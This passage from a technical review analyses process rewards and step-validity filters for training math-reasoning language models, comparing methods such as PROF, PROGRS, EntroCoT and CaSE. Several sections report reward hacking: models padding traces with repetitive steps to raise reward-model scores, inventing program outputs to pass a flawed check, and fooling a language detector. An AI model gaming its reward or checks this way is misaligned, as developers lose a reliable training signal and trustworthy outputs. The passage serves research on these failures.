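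A gain of two points could still be partly due to chance. Averaging over 16 attempts makes the test more precise, but it doesn't show how much the result would change if the researchers trained the model again. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated their training with 54 random seeds to establish a gain of 1.7 points for one model and with 60 to establish a gain of 0.8 points for another. Both gains came from a better choice of training problems, but simply doubling the initial learning rate of ordinary GRPO came within half a point of them.

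Singh and colleagues also tested a step reward based on sampled continuations, which was 1.5 points ahead of answer-only GRPO after the same number of updates. But the continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens, and when both methods used the same number of tokens, the step reward ended 14.3 points behind. PROF needs much less extra compute because it doesn't sample continuations during training.

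### Why adding PRM scores to the reward failed

The method in the last column of the accuracy table comes from *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025), which mixes the answer reward with a PRM score:

$$r = (1-\beta)\,r_{\text{answer}} + \beta\,r_{\text{PRM}}$$

Ye and colleagues averaged the PRM's step scores over each trace and set $\beta = 0.8$. With this weight, the formula can give a wrong answer a higher reward than a correct one. For example, a wrong answer with a mean step score of 0.9 gets 0.72, while a correct answer with a mean of 0.6 gets 0.2 + 0.48 = 0.68.

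In Ye and colleagues' experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model's entropy (a measure of how varied its outputs are) quickly fell towards zero, and its traces kept getting longer. They conclude that the model had learned to raise its average PRM score by adding repetitive steps. In one physics problem, it wrote a long-winded solution and still made a large error in calculating the power.

Such a collapse isn't inevitable. *ReasonFlux-PRM* reports results for the same Qwen PRM with two other models on four tests each. Accuracy was higher than with answer-only GRPO in six of the eight cases, the same in one and 0.3 points lower in one. The weight of 0.8 also came from an experiment with a different PRM, one trained to judge long reasoning traces. A smaller weight might have been fairer to the Qwen PRM, so PROF's lead over this baseline is weaker evidence for PROF than its lead over GRPO.

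With PROF, a high PRM score can't compensate for a wrong answer, but the model can still learn whatever habits the PRM scores highly among correct traces. The pressure to do so grows with the number of traces to choose from. Ye and colleagues sampled between 4 and 16 traces and always trained on four. As the number sampled increased, accuracy first rose and then fell, which they attribute to reward hacking. When they applied the filter only to correct traces, accuracy didn't fall until they sampled more than 12.

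### Which parts of the filter matter

Ye and colleagues tried several other ways to rank and select traces for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Ranking and selection | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Mean step score, balanced (PROF) | 51.7 |
| Lowest step score, balanced | 50.9 |
| Sum of step scores, balanced | 50.6 |
| Mean step score, original ratio of correct to wrong | 50.6 |
| No filter (GRPO) | 49.9 |
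| Number of steps instead of PRM scores | 47.6 |

The mean did best, even though high scores for several good steps can offset a low score for a bad one. Ye and colleagues suggest that the mean is more stable because a single PRM error changes it less than the minimum. But its advantage over the minimum comes entirely from one test, AMC23, where the mean scored 70.9% and the minimum 65.9%. On the other four tests, the minimum was slightly ahead on average.

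PROF's traces have more steps than GRPO's, but PROF is unlikely to be simply selecting for length, since ranking traces by their number of steps lowered accuracy (last row). During that run, the number of steps rose sharply and then suddenly dropped.

When Ye and colleagues kept a balanced subset of traces with correct and wrong answers but chose its members at random, as a method without a step check would, accuracy was only slightly higher than with GRPO. Filtering only the traces with correct answers gave nearly the same final accuracy as filtering both groups, though training was less efficient. Filtering only the traces with wrong answers did slightly worse.

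The worst of these selection methods ranked correct and wrong traces together by how well the quality of their steps matched the correctness of their answers. Traces with wrong answers often contain several good steps, which lowered their ranking. The method therefore removed too many of them, leaving too few relative to the correct traces.

The filter also seems to work with a weaker PRM. Ye and colleagues replaced theirs with Skywork-PRM-1.5B and report that PROF doesn't depend on a strong PRM. The LLaMA result suggests this has limits, at least when the PRM also filters traces with wrong answers.

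### Training only on correct traces

In GRPO, the model also learns from wrong traces, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of dropping flawed positives. RAFT++, a method from Xiong and colleagues, avoids this by using repeated rejection sampling, so the model learns only from correct traces. It also limits how far each update can move the model. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its outputs soon became less varied and GRPO overtook it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's final average accuracy on three tests was 56.1% with RAFT++ and 56.3% with GRPO.

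In the group of eight, RAFT++ would learn from all four correct traces, two of them flawed. A step filter that ranked these four perfectly and kept the best two would leave only the sound ones. Ye and colleagues combined PROF with RAFT++ and report that the filter helps there as well as with GRPO. Since RAFT++ has no wrong traces to balance or filter, this supports the view that selecting better correct traces helps by itself.

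### Whether the traces improve

To measure step quality, Ye and colleagues took problems that the PROF and GRPO versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had both answered correctly. They estimated each step's success rate from eight sampled continuations. PROF's steps had higher success rates on all five tests, with improvements of 9.2% on both MATH-500 and AMC23, 11.1% on AIME 2024, 15.9% on OlympiadBench and 37.4% on Minerva.

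These differences are much larger than the gains in accuracy, but success rates don't measure validity, since an invalid step can also reliably lead to the correct answer. The average success rate also rises when a trace spells out more of the routine work after the hard part, because success from those steps is almost certain.

PROF's traces became more detailed. On MATH-500, they had more steps, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet more often picked them as the more complete and detailed of two solutions. The PRM also gave them higher scores, but this is weak evidence because the same PRM had selected the training traces. In one example, the GRPO model skipped much of its derivation and made precision and rounding errors, while the PROF model wrote out each deduction correctly.

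The most relevant measure is the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning, which was 8% for GRPO and 6% for PROF. In an audit of 100 correct answers from each model, this difference would be only two traces. With independent samples, Ye and colleagues would need about 1,250 correct answers per model for a two-point gap to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Judging errors could also hide a larger effect. Suppose the judge finds every flawed trace but also rejects 4% of the sound ones. The true shares of flawed traces would then be about 4% and 2%, so PROF would have halved the share of flawed positives. A modest improvement is plausible either way, because the filter reduces the flawed share among correct traces by about a third when it can drop half of the correct traces, and by less when it can drop fewer.

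Other methods can produce larger differences. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a blind human audit of 100 problems that four trained models had all answered correctly. The auditors found flawed reasoning in 32% of the GRPO model's answers and in 18% of the answers from a model whose reward included an agreement score. A 14-point gap in a sample of this size is unlikely to be due to chance.

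### Keeping step scores but centring them

PROGRS, introduced in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (April 2026), trains on every trace and adds PRM scores to the advantages, after centring those of the wrong traces:

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{answer}} + \lambda \times \begin{cases} S_i & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ S_i - \bar{S}_{\text{wrong}} & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

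Here $A_i^{\text{answer}}$ is the usual answer-only advantage, $S_i$ is the trace's step score, $\bar{S}_{\text{wrong}}$ is the mean step score of the group's wrong traces and $\lambda$ is a weight. In an example from the paper, a model must maximize $(wx+xy+yz)/(w^2+x^2+y^2+z^2)$ for positive numbers. It assumes that all four numbers are equal and gets 3/4, although the true maximum is $(1+\sqrt{5})/4$, about 0.81. The argument reads well, so its step score is 0.736. The wrong traces in its group average 0.643, so its bonus is only 0.093.

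To penalize sudden changes, PROGRS also divides a trace into blocks of three steps and lowers a block's score if its step scores vary a lot. The earlier trace, with step scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.95, gets 0.74, compared with 0.85 without this penalty.

PROGRS leaves the step scores of correct answers uncentred because centring them too lowered accuracy in preliminary experiments. With the step scores from the PROF example and $\lambda = 0.5$, the advantages in the group of eight are +1.45 for the sound traces, +1.40 for the flawed positives and −0.95 or −1.05 for the wrong answers. PROGRS reinforces flawed positives more strongly than answer-only training, which gives them an advantage of +1, and only slightly less than sound traces. If all eight answers were correct, every trace would have a positive advantage, including those with errors.

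The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the hardest problems in the MATH collection. These are its average accuracies on six tests.

| Training | Traces per problem | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 8 | 30.7 |
| Answer only | 16 | 31.5 |
| PROGRS | 4 | 34.4 |
| PROGRS | 8 | 35.6 |
| PROGRS without centring | 8 | 32.2 |
| PROGRS without the penalty for sudden changes | 8 | 32.5 |
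| PRM filtering | 4 | 27.1 |

Centring raised accuracy by more than three points. Even without it, accuracy was slightly above the answer-only result, so adding PRM scores to the advantages did not cause the kind of collapse that Ye and colleagues observed.

PRM filtering may have done poorly where PROF did well because it discarded low-scoring traces from groups of only four, whereas PROF samples extra traces to make up for those it drops. The paper also compares PROGRS with the published results for PROF on the same base model. PROGRS scored higher on four of five tests and averaged 41.2%, compared with 39.6% for PROF, though the two methods used different training problems. PROGRS scored 7.6 points lower on Minerva, and its higher average depends on its 11.4-point lead on AMC23.

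PROGRS's advantage over answer-only training also shrank with a larger model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PROGRS with eight traces averaged 42.1%, while the better of the two answer-only models averaged 42.6%. PROGRS was ahead on three tests and behind on the other three. The researchers didn't check how often its correct answers had flawed reasoning, which matters because its reward does little to discourage such answers.

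## Filtering fine-tuning data by step validity

Step filters can also work outside reinforcement learning. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce a fixed set of worked solutions that developers choose before training starts.

The traditional filter is rejection sampling with only an answer check. STaR introduced this approach in 2022, and rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) followed in 2023. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *B-STAR*, write the quantity that RFT maximizes as an average over problems and sampled traces:

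$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}[\text{answer correct}] \times \log p(\text{trace} \mid \text{problem})\bigr]$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the trace. A trace with a wrong answer contributes nothing, and every trace with a correct answer counts equally. A step filter adds another condition:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}[\text{answer correct}] \times \mathbf{1}[\text{all steps valid}] \times \log p(\text{trace} \mid \text{problem})\bigr]$$

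Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EntroCoT*, give an example that this condition should remove. It comes from MetaMathQA, a large collection of model-written solutions. Jerry takes two 2-gram antacids that are 5% zinc and x 1-gram antacids that are 15% zinc, for a total of 650 milligrams of zinc. The trace counts only one of the two large antacids, so it solves 0.1 + 0.15x = 0.65 and gets x = 3.67. It then rounds down to 3 because Jerry can't take a fraction of an antacid. The correct equation is 0.2 + 0.15x = 0.65, which gives exactly 3.

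### What else changes when a filter becomes stricter

A stricter filter produces cleaner data but less of it. It also shifts the remaining data towards easier problems and shorter traces, because flawed positives are most common on hard problems. A simple comparison of two filters can't separate these effects.

Suppose a model attempts 100 easy, 100 medium and 100 hard problems, ten times each. The numbers are made up.

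| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces sampled | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Steps per trace | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Correct answers | 900 | 500 | 100 |
| Correct answers with only valid steps | 810 | 375 | 40 |
| Kept by an imperfect step check | 732 | 277 | 22 |

An answer filter keeps 1,500 traces, 6.7% of them for hard problems. A perfect step check keeps 1,225, of which 3.3% are for hard problems. The imperfect check in the last row finds every flawed trace but also wrongly rejects 2% of valid steps, so a sound trace passes 90% of the time if it has five steps but only 55% of the time if it has 30. With this check, hard problems make up about 2% of the data.

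Filtering removes many hard problems from the training data completely. If all 100 hard problems are equally difficult, the answer filter keeps at least one trace for about 65 of them, the perfect step check for about 34, and the imperfect check for about 20. Developers could compensate by sampling more, but with the imperfect check they would need about 46 attempts for each trace they keep for a hard problem, compared with 10 for the answer filter.

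Measuring the benefit of cleaner data alone requires comparing the step-filtered set with an equally large random sample of correct-answer traces. The two sets should also have the same number of traces from each problem and similar trace lengths. Few studies come close to matching the sets this way.

### Adding a PRM score to the answer check

Zeng and colleagues compared filtering solutions by answer alone with filtering by both the answer and a process reward model (PRM). They trained Mistral-7B on about 11,500 problems from the MATH dataset, in rounds of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning. They trained the PRM on labels from sampled continuations, and such labels tend to miss solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed steps.

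The combined filter is not a step filter in the sense above. It adds the two scores and keeps a trace if the sum is above zero:

$$\mathbf{1}[\text{answer correct}] + s_{\min} > 0$$

Here $s_{\min}$ is the trace's lowest step score, on a scale from −1 to 1. A trace with a correct answer and a worst step of −0.9 has a sum of 0.1, so it stays in. A trace with a wrong answer and a worst step of 0.2 also stays in. Under this formula, the filter removes almost no correct answers with flawed steps and lets in some wrong answers with plausible steps.

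The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training. The methods differ in what happens between rounds. ReST-EM, which resembles STaR, restarts from the original model each time, while iterative RFT continues from the latest model. Online RFT also continues from the latest model, and it keeps the state of the training algorithm.

| Method | GSM8K, answer | GSM8K, answer + PRM | MATH, answer | MATH, answer + PRM |
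|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReST-EM | 40.5 | 46.3 | 22.8 | 24.2 |
| Iterative RFT | 42.8 | 46.6 | 24.2 | 24.4 |
| Online RFT | 44.0 | 46.8 | 23.0 | 23.2 |

The PRM raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. On MATH it gained at most 1.4 points, or 7 of the 500 test problems. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the MATH problems were too hard for their PRM to judge.

The methods used the same number of training steps but may have used different numbers of distinct traces. Zeng and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the reasoning, and they state in a footnote that they don't distinguish correct answers with flawed steps from other correct answers. The filter removed hardly any correct answers with flawed steps, so its gains must have come from something else. Some of the wrong answers may have been useful. These would come mainly from hard problems, so the filter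 may have shifted the data toward hard problems, the opposite of what a strict filter would do.

The PRM also seems to have helped the model keep a variety of approaches. With answer filtering alone, the equations in its correct solutions became much less varied over the rounds, but the combined filter largely prevented this. Variety also mattered for accuracy. *B-STAR*'s own method, which adjusts both the randomness of sampling and the filter's threshold after each round, reached 53.8% on GSM8K. Adjusting only the randomness gave 53.1%, while adjusting only the threshold gave 49.1%.

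### Smaller datasets after filtering

EntroCoT filters existing collections of solutions written by stronger models, removing traces that at some point make success less likely. DeepSeek-R1 measures the entropy at each token, which is high where several continuations are plausible. A program then cuts the trace into five segments at high-entropy points. Qwen3-4B-Instruct receives the problem with the first one, two, three or four segments and tries to finish the solution eight times from each point. The filter keeps the trace only if the success rate never falls as segments are added.

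For example, a trace with success rates of 2/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 passes, while one with 5/8, 3/8, 6/8 and 8/8 fails. The antacid trace should fail, because most continuations of its faulty equation would give 3.67. But the filter, like labels from sampled continuations, would pass a trace that cancels the sixes in 16/64. The researchers also exclude the last segment from the check because it may contain the answer.

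Eight attempts per point give noisy estimates. If a sound trace contains routine work that leaves the true success rate at 50% at all four points, it passes only 11% of the time, because the measured rate usually falls somewhere by chance. A trace that raises the true rate steadily from 25% to 100% passes 82% of the time. If a problem is so easy that the small model always solves it, every trace passes, including flawed ones. Li and colleagues also set aside problems that the small model never solves. Both effects make the filter favour easy problems.

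The filter kept 344,000 of MetaMathQA's 395,000 examples and 480,000 of NuminaMath's 859,000. The researchers fine-tuned two models on the full and filtered collections and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. For the last column, they used the same filter but cut the traces at random points instead of high-entropy ones.

| Model | Collection | All data | EntroCoT | Filter with random cuts |
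|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MetaMathQA | 25.9 | 28.3 | 24.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NuminaMath | 32.5 | 35.2 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MetaMathQA | 25.2 | 27.6 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | NuminaMath | 40.9 | 46.1 | 40.7 |

EntroCoT raised average accuracy by 2.3 to 5.2 points even though the models trained on fewer examples. Without AMC23, a test with only 40 problems, the gains range from about 1.3 to 3.6 points.

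The last column makes the result harder to interpret. On MetaMathQA, the version with random cuts kept 332,000 examples, so it must share at least 281,000 with EntroCoT's 344,000. Yet the Llama models trained on these two sets differ by 3.6 points, more than the difference between EntroCoT and the full collection. The few examples that differ may have a large effect, or results may vary this much between training runs. Li and colleagues averaged only over evaluation runs.

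The comparison also lacks an answer-only filter and a random subset of the same size, so any difference in accuracy could come from removing flawed reasoning, removing wrong answers, or changing the mix of problems. The researchers measured only accuracy.

An example in EntroCoT shows how easily people can misjudge a step. A table marks the days on which Anna, Bill and Carl can't attend a meeting, and the task is to find the day when most people can. The trace counts the marks for each day and chooses the day with the fewest, which is Wednesday. This method is valid, but the paper faults the trace for counting the people who can't attend instead of those who can. The real errors are in the counts. The trace counts no marks for Wednesday instead of one, and one each for Monday and Friday instead of two. EntroCoT's filter could easily miss these errors, since a continuation from the wrong counts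 would still choose Wednesday.

*The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2025) compares an answer filter with a judge filter. Its benchmark, DC-CoT, tests ways of preparing a stronger model's traces for a smaller model. For text problems, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the traces and Llama-3.1-8B learned from them. The answer filter kept traces whose answers matched the reference, while the judge filter kept traces that a language model rated highly for coherence, correctness and clarity.

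| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | Average of seven text tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.6 | 9.3 | 37.4 |
| Answers without traces | 20.7 | 7.4 | 42.8 |
| All traces | 24.3 | 4.4 | 41.8 |
| Answer filter | 30.3 | 5.0 | 44.7 |
| Judge filter | 22.7 | 3.4 | 41.0 |

(For text problems, the paper's "No Selection" scores are identical to its scores for training without traces. The fair baseline for a filter is training on all traces, shown in the third row.)

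The answer filter raised the average by 2.9 points, while the judge filter lowered it by 0.8. The judge filter did better than the answer filter on only two of the seven tests. The paper nonetheless calls judge filtering "highly effective" and recommends it for text problems.

This result is stronger evidence against weak judges than against step checks. The judge rated whole traces and replaced the answer check instead of adding to it. Zhang and colleagues report close agreement between human experts and GPT-4o as the judge, but their experiments on text problems used Llama-2-70B, a much older and weaker model. They also don't report how many traces each filter kept, so the judge filter may have left less data. Every kind of training also lowered the model's MATH score, which is another reason for caution. The benchmark didn't measure the quality of the student's reasoning.

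### Comparisons at equal size

*ContextRL*'s fine-tuning experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of cleaner data, because it varied the share of flawed traces while keeping the dataset the same size. Accuracy differed by less than two points on every test. If this result is typical, even a perfect step filter would raise accuracy only slightly when dataset size is held constant, and losing hard problems to the filter could cancel out that gain.

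*What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains. In its method, CaSE (causal stepwise evaluation), a language model judges each step using only the problem and the earlier steps, so that later steps can't influence the verdict. The model judges whether the step is relevant, meaning it addresses a necessary part of the problem, and coherent, meaning it follows logically from the earlier steps. Coherence is close to the logical standard of validity, but relevance concerns usefulness.

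CaSE's filter checks steps for relevance and coherence but not correctness, so flawed solutions can pass it. Mathematics teachers labelled every step for relevance and coherence in solutions to a sample of grade-school problems. Among solutions with at least one error, 52% of those with only relevant and coherent steps had the correct answer, compared with 24% of the rest. Flawed solutions that pass the filter are therefore more likely than other flawed solutions to be flawed positives, which reach the correct answer despite an error.

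Do and colleagues used CaSE to filter data in two ways. First, they deleted low-quality steps from s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 worked examples from DeepSeek-R1. This shortens the examples without reducing their number, but it can leave gaps if a later step relies on a deleted one. Second, they chose 1,000 complete solutions in which every step passed. They drew these from the same pool of Gemini solutions as s1K, an earlier set of 1,000 that its creators had chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality.

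On three benchmarks, both methods gave higher accuracy than training on the original sets, and choosing complete solutions helped more. For that method, the paper also reports the percentage of the trained models' solutions that were correct, fully coherent and fully relevant.

| Model size | Training set | Correct | Coherent | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | s1K | 16.7 | 30.0 | 36.7 |
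| | CaSE | 18.9 | 36.7 | 42.2 |
| 8 billion | s1K | 18.9 | 40.0 | 47.8 |
| | CaSE | 24.4 | 41.1 | 45.6 |
| 32 billion | s1K | 30.0 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| | CaSE | 36.7 | 53.3 | 60.0 |

The figures are consistent with three runs on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, so the largest gain is only two more correct answers per run. Coherence rose for all three models and relevance for two of them. But CaSE was used both to select the training data and to score the results, so the models may have learned to produce steps that CaSE scores highly. CaSE also matches human labels imperfectly. With GPT-4o as the judge, its F1 for coherence was 0.77 on grade-school problems and 0.70 on harder ones.

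The datasets are the same size but may differ in difficulty. s1K consists of problems deliberately chosen to be hard, while a filter that requires every step to pass would tend to choose easier ones. Do and colleagues report that CaSE also outperformed random selection, which is a more neutral comparison. They didn't compare it with an answer filter, so their results don't show what a step check adds once the answers are known to be correct.

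The strongest evidence against filtering comes from *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* by Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), who ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build training data as part of the OpenThoughts project. To test each filter, they applied it to 63,200 responses written by DeepSeek-R1, drew 31,600 examples from what remained, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests after training on mathematical problems.

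| Filter | Examples | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63,200 | 65.6 |
| Random selection | 31,600 | 64.8 |
| Remove responses with long paragraphs | 31,600 | 64.5 |
| Keep the shortest responses | 31,600 | 63.7 |
| Remove responses not in English | 31,600 | 63.1 |
| Verification by a GPT model | 31,600 | 61.4 |

No filter did better than random selection, and verification did worst, scoring 3.4 points lower than random selection. Each score has a standard error of about one point, so the gap is probably too large to be evaluation noise alone. For programming and science, some filters did better than random selection, but none clearly improved on using all the data. Guha and colleagues therefore left out filtering when they built their final collection of 1.2 million examples.

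Doubling the number of examples raised accuracy by only 0.8 points, so a smaller dataset can't explain why verification did badly. A shift in difficulty might explain it, because responses that fail verification probably come mostly from hard problems, which seem to be valuable. When Guha and colleagues compared ways of choosing questions, keeping those to which a model gave the longest responses worked best for mathematics and science.

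The result doesn't show that invalid steps are harmless. The GPT model accepted or rejected whole responses, and no filter in the comparison scored individual steps. DeepSeek-R1 is a strong teacher, and its long traces may contain plenty of useful reasoning even when the answer is wrong. A weaker model trained on its own attempts has more errors to filter out. Guha and colleagues also measured only accuracy, so they could have missed a filter's improvements to the reasoning.

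But the result undermines the assumption that a stricter filter always produces better training data. It also fits the experiments in which lightly damaging traces had no measurable effect on accuracy. If most of a long trace is sound, discarding it for one bad step removes much more good reasoning than bad.

### Step labels for training a verifier

The case for filtering by steps is stronger when the model's task is to judge steps. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained ThinkPRM, a process reward model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict on each step. QwQ-32B-Preview generated the training data by checking solutions from PRM800K, a dataset with human labels for every step. The researchers kept a check only if its verdict on each step matched the human label, its format was correct and it wasn't too long.

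An outcome filter would judge a check only by whether its verdict on the whole solution was right. Suppose a solution has an error in step 4, but the model objects to step 2 and accepts the rest. An outcome filter would keep this check because the model correctly concluded that the solution is wrong, but Khalifa and colleagues' filter would reject it.

Collection stopped at 1,000 checks, which contained about 8,000 step verdicts. Fine-tuning on these checks raised every model's F1 on two difficult parts of ProcessBench. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained more than 70 points. Before fine-tuning, the models had often failed to give a usable verdict because they tried to solve the problem themselves or repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Much of the gain probably came from learning to give a usable verdict. ThinkPRM also scored up to 8 points higher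 on ProcessBench than conventional PRMs trained on about 100 times as many labels.

Khalifa and colleagues describe the filter as crucial to these results, but they trained a verifier, not a model that solves problems. The verifier's answers are its verdicts on each step, so comparing them with human labels is a more detailed answer check. A solver's steps lead to its answer, and no reference can list every valid sequence of steps. The filter also doesn't check the reasoning behind each verdict. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that the filtered data may still include correct verdicts that the model reached for bad reasons. These are flawed positives too, and the verifier learns from them.

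## How errors in the step check affect training

Every step check passes some flawed traces and fails some sound ones. The effect on training depends on how often the check makes these errors and whether the model can learn to cause them.

### What a gate lets through

Suppose 30% of a model's correct-answer traces are flawed, and a step check catches 80% of these and passes 85% of the sound ones. A hard gate would sort 1,000 correct-answer traces like this:

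| | Flawed | Sound | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct answers | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Rewarded | 60 | 595 | 9% |
| Not rewarded | 240 | 105 | 70% |

The step check cuts the flawed share of rewarded traces from 30% to about 9%, but it also denies reward to 15% of sound traces. If only 10% of traces were flawed, the same check would reject 80 flawed traces and 135 sound ones out of every 1,000. As a model's reasoning improves, a larger share of the traces the check rejects are sound.

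A check that judges each step separately favours short solutions over equally sound long ones, as it does when filtering fine-tuning data, because each extra step adds another chance of a wrong rejection. If the check has a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each valid step, a sound 40-step trace passes only 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67% of the time. To pass 85% of such traces, the check could wrongly reject only 0.4% of valid steps.

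This calculation assumes that errors on different steps are independent, but they probably cluster, since a check that misreads some notation may reject several steps of one trace and none of another. Clustering would reduce the number of sound traces that fail.

Errors in the step check may do the most harm on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A step check with the same pattern would often withhold rewards for correct solutions to the hardest problems, where rewards are already scarce.

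### Random errors weaken the signal

Gupta and Joshi describe these errors with a simple model. Let $r^*$ be the reward that the developer intends, either 1 or 0. In answer-only training, it is 1 for a correct answer. If it should also reflect valid reasoning, they note, a flawed positive that earns a reward is a false accept. With false-accept rate $f_a$ and false-reject rate $f_r$, the average reward that a trace actually receives is

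$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = f_a + (1 - f_a - f_r)\,r^*$$

A trace that deserves no reward gets an average reward of $f_a$, and one that deserves a reward gets $1-f_r$ on average. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the constant $f_a$. The remaining difference between good and bad traces is $J = 1 - f_a - f_r$, so random errors shrink the learning signal to $J$ times its error-free size.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the gap between the average advantages of good and bad traces is $J/\sigma$. In their idealized analysis, if $J$ is positive, errors slow learning down but good traces still take over. If $J$ is zero, nothing changes on average, and if it is negative, bad traces take over.

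Real training runs end before a model slowed by errors catches up. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Rad and colleagues on writing Python programs, the final score was 20.8 without errors. With $J = 0.3$, it was 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts. Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on MATH-500 after researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% without reversals. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although $J$ is 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts only slower learning.

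We can use $J$ to compare a hard gate with answer-only training when the aim is sound reasoning. Suppose half of a model's traces have the correct answer, the answer check is perfect, and the step check has the error rates from the first example. A trace is unsound here if its answer is wrong or its reasoning is flawed.

| Flawed share of correct answers | Reward | Unsound traces rewarded | Sound traces rejected | $J$ | Advantage gap |
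|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Answer only | 23% | 0% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 30% | Hard gate | 5% | 15% | 0.80 | 1.71 |
| 10% | Answer only | 9% | 0% | 0.91 | 1.82 |
| 10% | Hard gate | 2% | 15% | 0.83 | 1.70 |

The gate strengthens the overall signal slightly when 30% of correct answers have flawed reasoning, and weakens it when only 10% do. For this step check, $J$ is higher with the gate only if more than about 19% of the unsound traces have correct answers. But $J$ groups flawed positives with wrong answers, so even when the gate lowers $J$, it still separates sound traces from flawed positives, which answer-only training never does.

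False rejects also seem to matter in practice. Ding and colleagues trained with their specialized judge and with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the model they had built it from. The specialized judge gave better results. On FlawedPositiveBench, it had caught fewer flawed traces than Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but far fewer of its flags were wrong.

### Errors that a model can learn to cause

Step checks usually err in consistent patterns. For example, a judge may reject steps with unsimplified fractions, and a process reward model (PRM) may give late steps low scores. Gupta and Joshi call an error systematic if it depends on a property of the response, such as its format. A systematic false accept is exploitable if the model can produce responses with that property often enough for training to reinforce it.

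*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* shows how much the effect of a faulty check depends on which responses it wrongly accepts. The researchers trained models to add and subtract decimals, and made the answer check also accept any response that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start and still reasoned mostly correctly. Its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under an exact check. When the word was "python", the model wrote a program followed by an invented output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

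Systematic false rejects did less damage. In one run, the check rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic, although later than usual.

A hard gate limits the damage from an exploitable step check. If including the word "python" got responses past the step check but not the answer check, a response with an invented output would still fail the answer check. Even if the model learned to make every trace pass the step check, the reward would be the same as in answer-only training. The developer would have paid for a useless judge, and the traces might contain odd patterns, but the model would still have to find correct answers. Rewards that blend step scores with answer scores lack this protection, and some of them led to the collapses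 described earlier.

The gate does not protect against false rejects in the same way. For example, if a judge rejects traces that show self-correction, the model can get more reward by hiding its corrections.

### Errors in the answer check

Because a trace must pass both checks to earn a reward, a sound trace goes unrewarded if either check wrongly rejects it. If the answer check accepts 90% of sound traces and the step check independently accepts 85%, only 76.5% of sound traces earn a reward.

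Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop or a new line, and measured how often four widely used answer-checking programs still accepted them. Acceptance ranged from 53.8% to 95.2% on the kinds of answer each program is meant to handle. Two configurations of the same program, Math-Verify, disagreed on 49.9% of the rewritten answers. In Math-Verify's default configuration, 93.0% of the failures involved spaces, line breaks or punctuation.

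These percentages don't show how many rewards a model would lose in training, because models don't produce the variants as often as Xin's test did. Xin ran no training experiments. But a model can write every trace in a group with the same unexpected punctuation, and if the answer check rejects them all, the model learns nothing from that problem under GRPO. Developers can easily fix most of these errors by cleaning up the text before comparing answers.

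One of the answer-checking programs also accepted wrong answers. It allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. A step check might catch the mistake behind such an answer, so requiring both checks to pass can correct some false accepts, but it can't restore the reward for a sound trace that the answer check has rejected.

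### How models exploited step scores

*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* gives examples from the failed experiments that led to PS-GRPO. In one problem, the angles AOB, BOC and COD are in the ratio 2:3:4. The ray OM bisects AOB, the ray ON bisects COD, and the angle MON is 84°. The task is to find AOB.

The model's first three steps describe the diagram, note that OM and ON are bisectors, and state the plan to set up an equation. These steps contain no errors, but also almost no mathematics. The fourth step calculates 2/9 of 84° and gives 18.66°. This is wrong because the 84° angle, MON, covers only half of AOB, all of BOC and half of COD, or 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 of the 9 parts. Each part is therefore 14°, and AOB is 28°.

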